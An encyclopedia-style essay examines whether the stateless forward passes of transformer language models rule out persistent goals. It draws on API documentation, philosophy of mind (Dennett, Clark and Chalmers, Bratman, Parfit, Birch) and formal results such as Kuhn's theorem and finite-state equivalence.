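# Whether stateless transformer forward passes rule out persistent goals in language models

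## How a language model runs and why some conclude it cannot hold goals

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to follow a given passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do AI agents that write software or operate a web browser. Nearly all the leading models use a neural network design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. To write a reply, a transformer repeats the same computation for each word or part of a word, and the computation does not change the network. Computer scientists call such a function stateless because its output depends only on its current input.

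Some researchers conclude that such a system cannot hold a goal over time. This matters because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue an outcome for a long time and despite obstacles. If the conclusion were correct, the architecture alone would be enough reason to dismiss that worry, at least for models of the current design.

### From a message to a reply

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, contains a conversation in which the user writes "Hello, Claude" and the model answers "Hello!".

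Before the network processes the greeting, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. The program usually gives a common word its own token and splits rarer words into pieces. In a teaching exercise from Northeastern University, "Shakespeare" becomes "Sh" and "akespeare". A word's token includes the space before it, so the two words in "hello hello" get different numbers. Anthropic's sample counts 12 tokens for "Hello, Claude". The count is presumably this high because it includes markers that show who is speaking.

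The numbers then go through the network. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which uses the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, to compute new intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token in the input. A mechanism called attention lets the computation for each token use results from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the network produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. Raschka notes in *Autoregressive text generation* that it does this at every position in the input, but only the scores at the last position affect the next token. A short calculation turns these scores into probabilities. A forward pass is one such run from input to output.

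Oliveira, Figueiredo and colleagues (2023), in *DeepThought*, write what the model has learned as a conditional probability:

$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-1}, \ldots, w_{i-c})$$

Here $w_i$ is the next token and $c$ is the context length, the number of earlier tokens the model can take into account. The calculation uses only the weights, which stay the same, and the tokens to the right of the bar. The formula has no term for what the network did a moment ago or what it did yesterday with another user.

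After the forward pass produces probabilities for the next token, ordinary software outside the network picks one. It can take the most probable token every time, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) gives the example of "A cat is", which, under random sampling, a model might continue with "an animal" 90% of the time and "cute" 10% of the time.

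The software appends the chosen token to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back into the network. Charles University's *LLM Inference* (2025), a set of lecture slides, describes the procedure in five steps: start with a sequence of tokens, feed it to the model, select the next token, append it, and repeat from the second step. The loop stops when the model produces a token that marks the end of its turn, or when the reply reaches a limit the programmer set. For "Hello!" it stops after 6 tokens.

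After generating each token, the software could discard every activation and still get the same probabilities for the next token, because it could recompute the activations from the text. In practice, it stores some of them in a key-value cache to avoid repeating that work.

### What happens when the user writes again

In Anthropic's sample, the user then asks, "Can you describe LLMs to me?" The program sends the original greeting, the model's "Hello!" and the new question together, so the input grows from 12 tokens to 30. Generating the 309-token answer takes about 309 forward passes, each of which depends on a text that begins with "Hello, Claude".

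Anthropic says its API, the channel through which other programs use the model, is stateless, so the programmer must always send the full conversation history. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes requests to its models as "independent and stateless" and illustrates this with a knock-knock joke. The message "Orange." makes sense only if the same request also contains "knock knock" and "Who's there?".

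Anthropic's guide adds that Claude may not have written the earlier replies. A programmer can write a reply, label it as the model's, and send it with the rest of the conversation. The network has no private record to compare it with.

Companies have recently begun to store conversation history for their customers. OpenAI offers a conversation object that a program can pick up again on another day or another device. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company introduced a trial version of "message threads" on November 2, 2026, in which its server keeps the conversation and the customer sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. The model still needs the earlier text, wherever it is stored. When a developer using OpenAI's service refers to an earlier response instead of resending the text, OpenAI still bills all the earlier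 tokens as input.

### Four spans of time

Both "stateless" and "persistent" change their meaning with the stretch of time in question. The debate involves at least four.

| Span | What it covers | What stays in place throughout |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | The computation of a single token | The weights, the input, and the activations as they build up layer by layer |
| One reply | All the passes of a single call to the model | The growing text, and stored activations in the key-value cache |
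| One conversation | Every call that includes the same growing text | The text, as long as it fits within the model's limit |
| Many conversations | Separate uses, often by different people | The weights, and any files or notes outside the model that a program puts back into the context |

A conversation can be very long. OpenAI's guide gives a limit of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, while Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, accepts a million. An agent may spend hours on one task inside a single conversation, calling the model dozens of times, and the user's original request can stay in the text for every call. The request is gone when a new conversation starts. So a goal might last through one conversation but not carry over to the next.

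Authors often use "persistence" for different lengths of time. In *Position*, a paper against treating language-model agents as normal agents, Perrier and Bennett (2025) use "persistence" for an identity that holds across separate instances and "continuity" for one that holds within a single instance. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) use "persistence" to mean that a representation of a goal stays active while the model writes a few lines of code. Perrier and Bennett's doubt that language-model agents persist doesn't contradict Sen Sharma and colleagues' finding of persistence in a language model, because the time spans differ by several orders of magnitude.

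### The argument in premises

Put as plainly as possible, the case against lasting goals runs as follows.

1. A persistent goal needs something in the system that lasts.
2. A forward pass keeps nothing once it ends.
3. The weights do not change in use, and so record nothing that happens.
4. Therefore the model has no persistent goals.

Premise 1 is appealing because it seems to fit how people hold goals. Someone who decides in the morning to buy milk on the way home must retain that decision through the day, even while thinking about other things. In their account of agency, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil make the related claim that an agent's actions and goals always depend partly on its "accessible history", meaning what it has learned and achieved so far. Their example is a capuchin monkey that learns from its peers to crack food open with a stone and then forms the new goal of cracking other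 things. But they also hold that every autonomous system has goals that its designer, or evolution, gave it in advance. On their account, a missing history would therefore count only against goals that a system forms for itself. How much premise 1 requires depends on what a goal is (see "What a goal is and what it takes for one to persist") and on whether steady behaviour needs an inner record (see "How a function without memory can behave as if it had one").

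Researchers usually state premise 2 about calls rather than single passes. According to *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), each call "resets the computation", and the model processes its context every time as if it had never seen the conversation before. Chat products seem continuous because they put the history back into the context. Sen Sharma and colleagues give a more exact limit for what happens within one reply. They say a transformer cannot carry a state forward for more tokens than it has layers left. When the computation at one token uses a result from an earlier token, it does so at a higher layer, so a state passed from token to token moves up through the layers until none are left. The main model in their study has 64 layers, so a state that forms at layer 55 can be carried forward for at most nine tokens, while a reply may run to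 thousands.

Yet the same researchers could detect the model's current sub-goal at successive tokens while it wrote the code. They propose that the model works out the goal afresh from the instructions and the progress visible in the text. If so, premise 2 can be true while the model's behaviour remains consistent with its goal (see "What the key-value cache carries from one token to the next" and "Goals held in the text of a conversation"). The premise matters more for decisions that are never written in the text. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes several failures to the lack of a "silent buffer" for holding such commitments (see "Choices that are never written down").

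Nobody in this literature disputes that premise 3 describes ordinary use. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) states that models that adapt their behaviour during a task do not retain the history of the interaction, and that the interaction does not alter their weights. But the premise does not rule out a goal that training had already built into the weights, because such a goal would not need the weights to record anything afterwards (see "Goals held in the weights").

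Premise 1 requires something lasting in the *system*, but the conclusion is about the *model*. Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion follows only if the system consists entirely of weights and forward passes. A chatbot or agent in use also contains the text of its conversation and sometimes a store of notes (see "Memory that outlasts a conversation").

### Two versions from researchers

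Oliveira and colleagues made a version of this argument in a short 2023 position paper on whether language models could have agency or motivations of their own. They argue that an agent needs internal states, meaning memory, and must base its choices on them. A language model has "only a limited state", the sequence of tokens in its context. Its weights hold no state because they are fixed after training. The context is finite and starts empty in each new conversation. They conclude that language models by themselves cannot have the features of agency, no matter how much data they are trained on.

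They then consider ten properties that people commonly associate with agents. They say language models, which they call "essentially stateless systems driven by prompts", lack five of them: autonomy, goal-oriented behaviour, persistence, learning, and intent or purpose. They grant the models some ability to sense (by taking in tokens), adapt to the input so far, make decisions and act (by producing tokens).

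The phrase "essentially stateless systems driven by prompts" combines two objections, that a model lacks memory and that it acts only when somebody gives it an input. The lack of memory explains why a model does not learn from its users, as the paper says, and why nothing survives the end of a conversation. The missing autonomy and purpose seem to follow instead from the need for an input, and a system with a perfect memory could have the same limitation. Oliveira and colleagues grant that the context is a state, and although it is finite, so is the memory of every computer and brain. Their argument is therefore good when applied to many conversations but much weaker against a goal that lasts through a single long conversation.

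They do not think the obstacle is permanent. To supply the missing abilities, they write, engineers would need to add memory, the ability to adapt to new situations, and mechanisms for pursuing goals. They cite systems that had begun to add these by 2023, among them AutoGPT, which ran a language model in a loop and ranked its goals by priority. They accept that such agents show goal-oriented behaviour, but are still concerned that either people impose the goals or the system finds them by random exploration. Their own proposal, DeepThought, combines a language model, a supervisor module with a working memory, and a long-term store of whatever the system has attended to.

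Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that agents built on language models remain "ontologically stateless" even with external memory and tools. Putting earlier messages back into the context makes an agent more consistent, but they attribute any resulting persistence to how the earlier text is selected, summarised or appended. If that text is shortened or reworded, the agent may lose or reverse its previous decisions.

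Oliveira and colleagues would count added memory as part of a new and more capable system, while Perrier and Bennett treat it as an addition to a model that is still stateless. They disagree about where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, not about what the network does, so no experiment on the network could settle the question. Perrier and Bennett also don't draw the unqualified conclusion in step 4. They hold that statelessness, together with randomness, sensitivity to small changes of wording and dependence on language, makes an agent's identity unstable, and they want developers to measure that instability before, during and after deployment.

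### Arguments that do not depend on memory

Several writers reach a similar conclusion for other reasons. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Keshet (2026) argues that transformers bear no moral responsibility because they cannot hold commitments. He reasons that their outputs have meaning only for the people who interpret them, and that a random draw from a probability distribution is not a choice. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, contrasts the narrow targets of software with the drives that evolution gave animals, and remarks that AI systems without a prompt would "just sit there impassively until the end of time". He touches on persistence when he quotes the researcher Eric Drexler on systems that call models for brief tasks with "no persistent, unified entity" behind them, but his main point is about where drives come from.

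In Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow compares AI to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which follows simple instructions and has no desires. Because a Turing machine has unlimited memory, Fortnow's objection would apply equally to a language model that remembered everything. Answering the argument from statelessness would therefore not affect his position or Keshet's.

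## What a goal is and what it takes for one to persist

Premise 1 of the argument against lasting goals was that a persistent goal needs something in the system that lasts. Whether that is true depends on what it is to have a goal, and there are three main accounts. On the behavioural account, a system has a goal if it keeps steering towards an outcome despite obstacles. On the representational account, an internal representation of the outcome must guide the system's choices. On the autonomy account, the system must itself produce and sustain the norms by which things go well or badly for it. A system without memory could have persistent goals on one of these accounts and lack them on another.

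### Goals as steering

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Someone playing a chess program, for example, does better to assume that it is trying to win than to work out what its circuits will do next. Keeling and Street (2026) write in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that, on Dennett's view, a system has mental states when attributing them to it lets people predict its behaviour efficiently, accurately and robustly.

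The AI safety researcher Nate Soares uses a similar idea in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. In an example he borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another safety researcher, people might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it ejected oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in. Soares makes no claim about what happens inside such a machine. He treats wanting as a matter of degree and expects more of it in any AI that can finish long projects, because a system that went off course after each setback would rarely reach its target.

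Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned a behavioural account into a measurement. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

$$GD = \frac{E[R_{\pi}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi^*_c \in \Pi_c} E[R_{\pi^*_c}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $E[R_{\pi}]$ is the model's average score on a task, $E[R_{\pi_0}]$ is the average score from choosing actions at random, and the first term of the denominator is the best average score possible at the model's level of ability. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and can first take any number of imprecise measurements of each block. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 17, and a model that made full use of the same measuring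 skill would average 18. The model's goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67, whereas even a weak model would score 1 if it made full use of its ability.

Some of their tests disrupted the model's work. In one, the software replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. In another, a tower collapsed once it reached a certain height, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried again. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Many took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Developers have since released far more capable models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

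The definition is still useful because it describes a model as a "policy", a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given an input, and a forward pass also computes probabilities from an input. A system could therefore be fully goal-directed in this sense without keeping anything between actions, provided that each input shows the task and the current position of the blocks. On the behavioural account, only the direction of the behaviour has to last. Statelessness is a problem only when missing information would change that direction, for instance when the original request no longer fits in the context.

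Critics think this makes it too easy for a system to count as having a goal. In the discussion under Soares's post, one commenter objected that language models already work around obstacles when a prompt tells them to achieve something. If that counts as wanting, then a user can change what the model wants by changing the prompt. The commenter said that arguments about dangerous AI depend on wants that people cannot control. Another commenter asked why someone couldn't run a long project by asking a model at each step which action would best serve the outcome. The project would keep moving towards its intended outcome, but the model might be aiming only to answer each question well. This possibility is a reason to examine the system's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

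### Goals as representations that guide choice

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (final version 2026), the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein describe the representational account, which they associate with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. On this view, a mental state is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role in the system. For example, a representation of a finished bridge is a goal if the system uses it to select actions that lead to a finished bridge, but not if the system treats it the same way as its representations of floods and earthquakes.

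Researchers can test whether a model represents something internally and uses that representation. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program, called a probe, predicted from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information, so researchers also edit the activations and check whether the model's next move changes to suit the altered board. A representation of the board is closer to a belief than to a goal, but researchers could test for a goal in the same way. They would look for a representation of the intended outcome, change it, and check whether the model's choices shifted towards the new outcome.

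On this account, a goal persists only if a representation of the same outcome controls each relevant choice the system makes. One physical state does not obviously have to survive from each choice to the next. A series of new representations would be enough if they had the same content and the same effect on behaviour. Sen Sharma and colleagues, for example, proposed that their model recomputed its current sub-goal as it wrote code. Statelessness is a problem for a stricter version of the account, in which a single internal state has to endure. Anyone who prefers that version needs to explain why the state's survival matters if its replacements function in exactly the same way.

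### Goals that a system sets for itself

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies a much more demanding account from research on how minds depend on living bodies. On this account, an agent must maintain itself as a distinct individual, have norms that arise from this self-maintenance, and be the source of its own interactions with its surroundings.

One example of a system with a goal is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its metabolism continually produces its parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water outside. The bacterium dies if this process stops, so sugar is good for it and some other chemicals are bad. It regulates its movement accordingly, swimming towards higher concentrations of sugar and absorbing what it finds. Human goals can rest on habits as well as metabolism. People form an identity by acting, and particular tasks matter to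 them because of that identity. A hospital patient may benefit when a nurse turns them over in bed, but the patient has not acted.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that ChatGPT fails the requirements for individuality and norms, and partly fails the requirement to be the source of its interactions. People build and maintain it, it faces no risk of decay that its own actions could prevent, and its training objective came from outside. On whether it is the source of its interactions, they note that ChatGPT has "no internal state" and merely responds to prompts, but they accept that feeding its output back into its input makes it less purely reactive, especially in an agent.

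Statelessness matters to the autonomy account because a self-maintaining system has to be changed by what it does. Acting on a habit strengthens it, for example, but a conversation does not change a model's weights. Adding memory would not be enough to give the model goals of its own, however, because people would still maintain the hardware and choose the training objective. The account therefore supports the conclusion that language models lack goals, but mostly for reasons other than their lack of memory.

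It also leaves open how such a system will behave. Barandiaran and Almendros say it is too early to judge whether agents built on language models can operate "as if" they were genuine agents, and they accept that the models could comfortably count as agents under representational theories of mind. If the worry is that an AI will pursue a harmful outcome for weeks, the behavioural account covers it, regardless of who or what set the goal.

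### Sleep and the empty milk carton

A doctoral student in dreamless sleep still wants to finish her thesis, though she isn't thinking about it and perhaps nothing in her brain represents it at that moment. Her goal is dispositional, meaning that she will act on it when circumstances call for it. It becomes active, or "occurrent" as philosophers say, when she wakes up and opens her draft. Goldstein and Levinstein quote a definition by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that makes every desire dispositional. Under this definition, someone who desires an outcome is disposed to do whatever would lead to it if their beliefs were correct.

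The sleeping student is compatible with premise 1, because the structure of her brain lasts through the night, but she shows that what lasts can be inactive. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a language model would store dispositional representations in its weights and occurrent ones in its activations. If training has put a goal in the weights, a model between calls resembles the sleeping student, and its goal may be more stable than hers because using the model does not change its weights (see "Goals held in the weights"). The comparison fails for anything that has come up since training, because the weights don't record it, whereas the student wakes up knowing what her supervisor told her yesterday.

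A goal can persist by staying active or by being rebuilt whenever it is needed. A man who repeats "milk" under his breath all the way to the shop keeps his goal active continuously. His flatmate forgets about milk as soon as she closes the fridge, but each time she opens it she sees the empty carton and wants milk again. Her goal is rebuilt each time, and as long as nobody throws the carton away, she will probably buy some in the end.

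### Amnesia and the notebook

People with dense amnesia cannot form lasting new memories, though they may keep much of what they learned before their illness or injury. They still want things. A patient may ask for tea, forget having asked, and ask again because he is still thirsty. He may want to see his daughter whenever he thinks of her, because his affection rests on old memories. But if he promises in the morning to ring her at noon, he will lose the promise by then unless somebody writes it down. His body and old memories can recreate the first two wants but not the promise.

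Barandiaran and Almendros compare GPT to Leonard Shelby, the amnesiac in Christopher Nolan's film *Memento*, who uses photographs and written instructions to regain the agency his injury took from him and hunt for the man who killed his wife. But Leonard deliberately leaves himself a misleading clue, forgets that he did so, and later pursues the wrong man in good faith. A language model can make the same kind of error when a programmer forges one of its earlier replies.

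In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down useful information in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory, and that Otto believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

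Otto's notebook contains a belief, while his wish to see the exhibition is in his head. If he wrote "See the exhibition" in the notebook and forgot about it overnight, then by the same reasoning he would still have the goal while he slept, even though nothing in his brain preserved it.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa developed the main objection, which is that something can constantly affect a mind without being part of it. On their view, the notebook causes some of Otto's thoughts but contains none of his beliefs or goals. Overnight, then, he has no goal of seeing the exhibition, and he forms one when he reads the note in the morning. Clark and Chalmers tried to keep their argument from applying to every book in the library by limiting it to information that Otto regularly uses, can easily reach and automatically trusts. The text of a conversation satisfies the first two conditions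 better than Otto's notebook does, since every forward pass depends on it. It is less clear that the model automatically trusts the text, because much of it comes from other people and the model may reject some of it.

Premise 1 does not help the sceptic, whichever side is right about Otto's notebook. If the notebook is part of his mind, his goal lasts through the night. If it is only a tool, he rebuilds the goal in the morning and still goes to the museum. Only the notebook lasts in the second case, and a sceptic about goals in language models would need a reason to say that it cannot be part of the *system*.

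### What an intention adds

Intending to do something depends more heavily on continuity than wanting to do it. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are parts of larger plans. People settle some questions in advance because they have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions.

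Suppose a woman who wants a holiday decides on Monday to visit Lisbon in June rather than Porto. She now has to work out how to get there, turns down invitations that clash with the trip, and does not reopen the choice without a good reason. On Tuesday she can book a hotel because she has already chosen the city.

A traveller who likes Lisbon and Porto equally decides on Monday to holiday in Lisbon. Her desire for a holiday could disappear every night and return every morning without much harm. But her reasons do not determine which city she chooses, so if she deliberated again on Wednesday, she might choose Porto after paying for a room in Lisbon. Only a trace of Monday's decision can prevent this, unless she happens to deliberate in exactly the same way each time. A system can recover a goal from unchanged reasons, but it cannot count on recovering an arbitrary choice from them.

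A language model writing software makes many arbitrary choices, such as what to call a function. Once the name is in the text, later forward passes can use it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that coding agents often write a bullet-point plan and then follow it, which is close to what Bratman describes. The model still has to treat the plan as settled. If it reconsidered the entire plan at every step, it would have a record of the plan but not an intention in Bratman's sense. If the model never writes a choice down, later passes may have nothing to use (see "Choices that are never written down").

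### Whether rebuilding counts as persisting

The best case against goals that are rebuilt at each step adapts an argument by the philosopher Jonathan Birch about whether anyone is really there throughout a conversation with a chatbot. As Keeling and Street report, Birch emphasises that each step is a separate event, and that data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might process three consecutive steps. He grants that every copy of the model could reconstruct the beliefs and desires that an agent with that conversation history might plausibly have. But he thinks these beliefs and desires would probably differ substantially from step to step, because the activations at one step do not determine those at the next.

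Birch offers an analogy with British patients, who used to see the same doctor each time and now often see a different one. If the first doctor wrote a complete transcript of every appointment, the second would know what had happened but would not become the first doctor. Applied to goals, the argument is that the second doctor may read the treatment plan, adopt it and give the patient the same treatment, but in doing so forms a new, matching intention rather than continuing the first doctor's.

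*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a reply to Birch, argues that the doctor analogy leaves out too much. The second doctor has a different brain, a different past and perhaps a different level of alertness that morning, and all of these affect what she thinks. Two copies of a language model have the same weights, and the text is their only input. To match that, the second doctor would need the same brain state and history of experience as the first. Keeling and Street similarly say that a functional duplicate of the first doctor would presumably be psychologically continuous with him. They admit that the reply is weaker when a company sends different messages in one conversation to models of different sizes.

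Both replies draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who explained psychological continuity as overlapping chains of direct connections between mental states, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. The earlier state must help to cause the later one. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* argues that Parfit allows any kind of cause, so a written record can provide the connection as well as a brain can. It also argues that random sampling doesn't break the chain. Someone might list five possible activities, give each a probability, and commit to whichever one a random draw selects. If the draw selects a walk, he is still carrying out his earlier decision when he takes it.

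This seems right when the earlier goal shaped the text and the text then helps produce the same goal again. The second doctor's intention matches the first's because the first doctor wrote it down. A forged reply is different, because a model that continues a plan a programmer wrote under its name has acquired a new goal, much as a person with a false memory might keep a promise he never made. Such cases show that the process can fail, as ordinary memory can.

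Birch's point about activations still limits the reply. A sentence such as "I'll look at the accounts first" fits both an honest audit and a plan to steal money. If the model had one of these aims when it wrote the sentence, the next forward pass will recover that aim only if something else in the text points to it or the weights reliably produce it. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, accordingly ties both what users talk to and its "quasi-desires" to the memory thread of a conversation. A goal in such a thread might belong to the model or to a character it plays (see "Goals held in the text of a conversation").

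### Goldstein and Levinstein on enduring goals

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but inconclusive evidence that the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They leave open whether models such as ChatGPT have anything like "enduring goals or values", as they did in their 2024 preprint.

The obstacle they worry about most is instability. A small change in a prompt's wording can alter a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to explain all that behaviour by a single goal. They suggest two possible replies. One is that each session creates a separate agent. A model asked for poetry on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday would be two agents, and the chess agent would want to win and have no interest in poetry. The other is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies all the varied behaviour.

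These replies disagree about how long a goal can last. If every session is a new agent, a goal can last only for a session, whereas a model that always wants to please the user has one goal that lasts through every session. The second idea is hard to test because a model that wanted to please people and a model that simply followed instructions, with no underlying goal, would both write poetry for one user and play chess with another. To tell them apart, researchers would need cases where following the instruction would displease the user.

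The 2026 version adds a discussion of coding agents, which split large tasks into parts, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe this behavior in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, but they see complications. Users set the agents' goals, each session begins without memories of earlier ones, and training may have produced competing tendencies with no clear order of priority.

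Only some of this bears on whether a goal can last. A goal that comes from outside can still persist, as when an employee spends years on one her manager set. A blank start prevents a goal from carrying over between sessions but does not end it within one. Agents with stored notes do not start blank (see "Memory that outlasts a conversation"), and *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that a longer lifetime and persistent memory might make it legitimate to speak of an agent's needs and desires. Competing tendencies are the more serious problem, because they could divert an agent in the middle of a task. Goldstein and Levinstein propose that researchers vary the prompts in strategic games and measure whether the models' plans stay the same.

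## How a function without memory can behave as if it had one

A forward pass can be stateless without the whole system being stateless, although Oliveira and colleagues describe language models as stateless systems. A function that reads a record of what has happened can behave exactly like a machine with an internal memory if the record is complete and the function can do enough computation to process it.

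### A lamp that lights on every third press

One way to build a lamp that lights on every third press of a button is to put a counter inside it. The counter starts at 0, and each press adds 1. When it reaches 3, the lamp lights and the counter returns to 0. Between presses the counter is at 0, 1 or 2, and that number is the lamp's state.

Another engineer builds the lamp without a counter. At every press, a printer adds a line to a roll of paper. A circuit then counts all the lines and lights the lamp if the total is divisible by 3. The circuit keeps nothing between presses, but nobody pressing the buttons could tell the two lamps apart.

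The same replacement works for any deterministic machine, meaning one that involves no chance. Suppose the machine is in state $s_t$ when it receives the input $x_t$. One rule, $u$, updates the state, and another, $g$, produces the output $y_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = u(s_t, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(s_t, x_t)$$

A function that has all the inputs can begin with the starting state $s_1$, apply $u$ to each earlier input in turn until it arrives at $s_t$, and then apply $g$:

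$$y_t = g\big(u(\ldots u(u(s_1, x_1), x_2) \ldots, x_{t-1}),\, x_t\big)$$

The right-hand side contains only the inputs and a fixed starting state. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), a paper on decisions under incomplete information, describes this as unrolling the update rule. It calls the result a "history compression function" because the function turns a long history into a single current state.

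The paper roll can be much shorter if the printer also marks the presses that lit the lamp. The circuit then needs to read only the last two lines, and it lights the lamp if there are two lines and neither is marked. A language model has this kind of record because the software adds the model's own output to its input.

### Where the state is

Researchers have long described agents as functions of their history. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) defines an "agent function" that maps everything an agent has perceived so far to an action, and distinguishes it from the program that implements it. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) describes every agent with two functions, one from histories to states and one from states to action probabilities. Even a chess program with a large memory has an agent function, which itself stores nothing. If such a description ruled out lasting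 goals, no agent that fits these definitions could have them, however good its memory.

It is also possible to define a state without looking inside the machine. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) puts two histories, $h$ and $h'$, in the same state if the agent would act in the same way after either of them, whatever it observed next:

$$h \sim h' \iff \Pr(\text{actions} \mid \text{observations}, h) = \Pr(\text{actions} \mid \text{observations}, h')$$

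The actions and observations here are future ones, and the equality must hold for every possible sequence of observations. By this definition both lamps have three states. Four presses put either lamp in the same state as seven, because both leave it two presses from lighting. The states of a language model are then groups of contexts that lead to the same later behaviour. If one context makes a model keep working towards a finished program through all kinds of setbacks and another does not, they put the model in different states.

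Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, proves that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states. The proof assumes that the software chooses tokens without randomness. The number of states can be enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of a million tokens allow about $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ full contexts. A language model's state can last as long as the task does, even if it is "finite and volatile", as Oliveira and colleagues describe it.

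Viriyasuthee also shows that what a stateless function can compute depends on the system around it. In his framework, the function can read only a small part of a memory at any moment, but it can write to the memory and move around in it. He proves that this system can compute anything a Turing machine can. An ordinary Turing machine keeps its data on a tape and its current state in a separate internal register. Viriyasuthee's function has no register, so it writes the current state into the memory beside the data and reads it back at the next step.

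### Random choices and Kuhn's theorem

Randomness seems to be a problem for this argument. An agent could toss a coin in the morning, use the result to choose a goal, and pursue that goal all day. The result is not among the agent's inputs, so a function of those inputs alone cannot recompute it.

The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player who remembers everything she has seen and done in a game doesn't need to settle her random choices in advance. She can choose randomly at each decision, with odds suited to what has happened so far, and every course the game might take will be exactly as likely as if she had picked a complete plan at random before the start.

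A pure strategy is a complete plan that specifies a choice for every situation the player can tell apart. A mixed strategy gives each pure strategy a probability, and the player draws one at the start and follows it. A behavioural strategy instead gives probabilities to the available choices in each situation separately. A player has perfect recall if, at every decision, she remembers what she knew and what she chose at all her earlier decisions. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states the theorem that in games with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that gives the same probability to every possible ending, whatever strategies the other players use.

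To find the probability of making choice $c$ after history $h$, the player considers only the plans that agree with what she has done so far:

$$b(c \mid h) = \frac{\text{total probability of plans that agree with } h \text{ and choose } c}{\text{total probability of plans that agree with } h}$$

In the textbook's example, a player first chooses $a$ or $b$. If she chooses $b$ and her opponent answers with $d$, she then chooses $e$ or $f$. Her mixed strategy draws a plan at random, with probability 1/12 for $(a,e)$, 4/12 for $(a,f)$, 2/12 for $(b,e)$ and 5/12 for $(b,f)$. In the matching behavioural strategy, she chooses $b$ with probability 7/12. If she reaches the second choice, she knows she chose $b$, so only $(b,e)$ and $(b,f)$ are still possible, and she picks $e$ with probability (2/12) / (7/12), or 2/7. If the opponent plays $d$ two-thirds of the time, the probability that she plays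 $b$ and then $e$ is 4/36 under both strategies. The behavioural strategy requires her to remember her own moves, but she doesn't have to remember a plan because she never draws one.

Perfect recall is essential. Consider a man who packs for the beach or the mountains and then drives to one of them. He can toss a coin at the start and go to the beach with swimming trunks half the time and to the mountains with boots the other half. But suppose he has forgotten both the toss and what he packed by the time he gets into the car. If he packs for the beach with probability $p$ and drives there with probability $q$, he takes his trunks to the mountains with probability $p(1-q)$. To rule that out, he must either never pack for the beach or always drive there, and in both cases he gives up one of the two holidays he wanted. He can avoid this by opening the suitcase before he sets off and driving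 to the place he packed for.

Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, prove that perfect recall is necessary for the equivalence as well as sufficient. They treat a player who decides at several moments as a separate decision-maker at each moment, with its own information. Perfect recall then means that each decision-maker has all the information its predecessors had and knows what they did. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) extends the theorem to games in which players may be unaware of some possible moves.

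This is close to how a language model produces text. Each forward pass is a separate decision-maker that receives the earlier tokens in its context, including those that earlier passes helped to choose. As long as nothing has dropped out of the context, the passes meet Kuhn's condition.

### An agent with two possible goals

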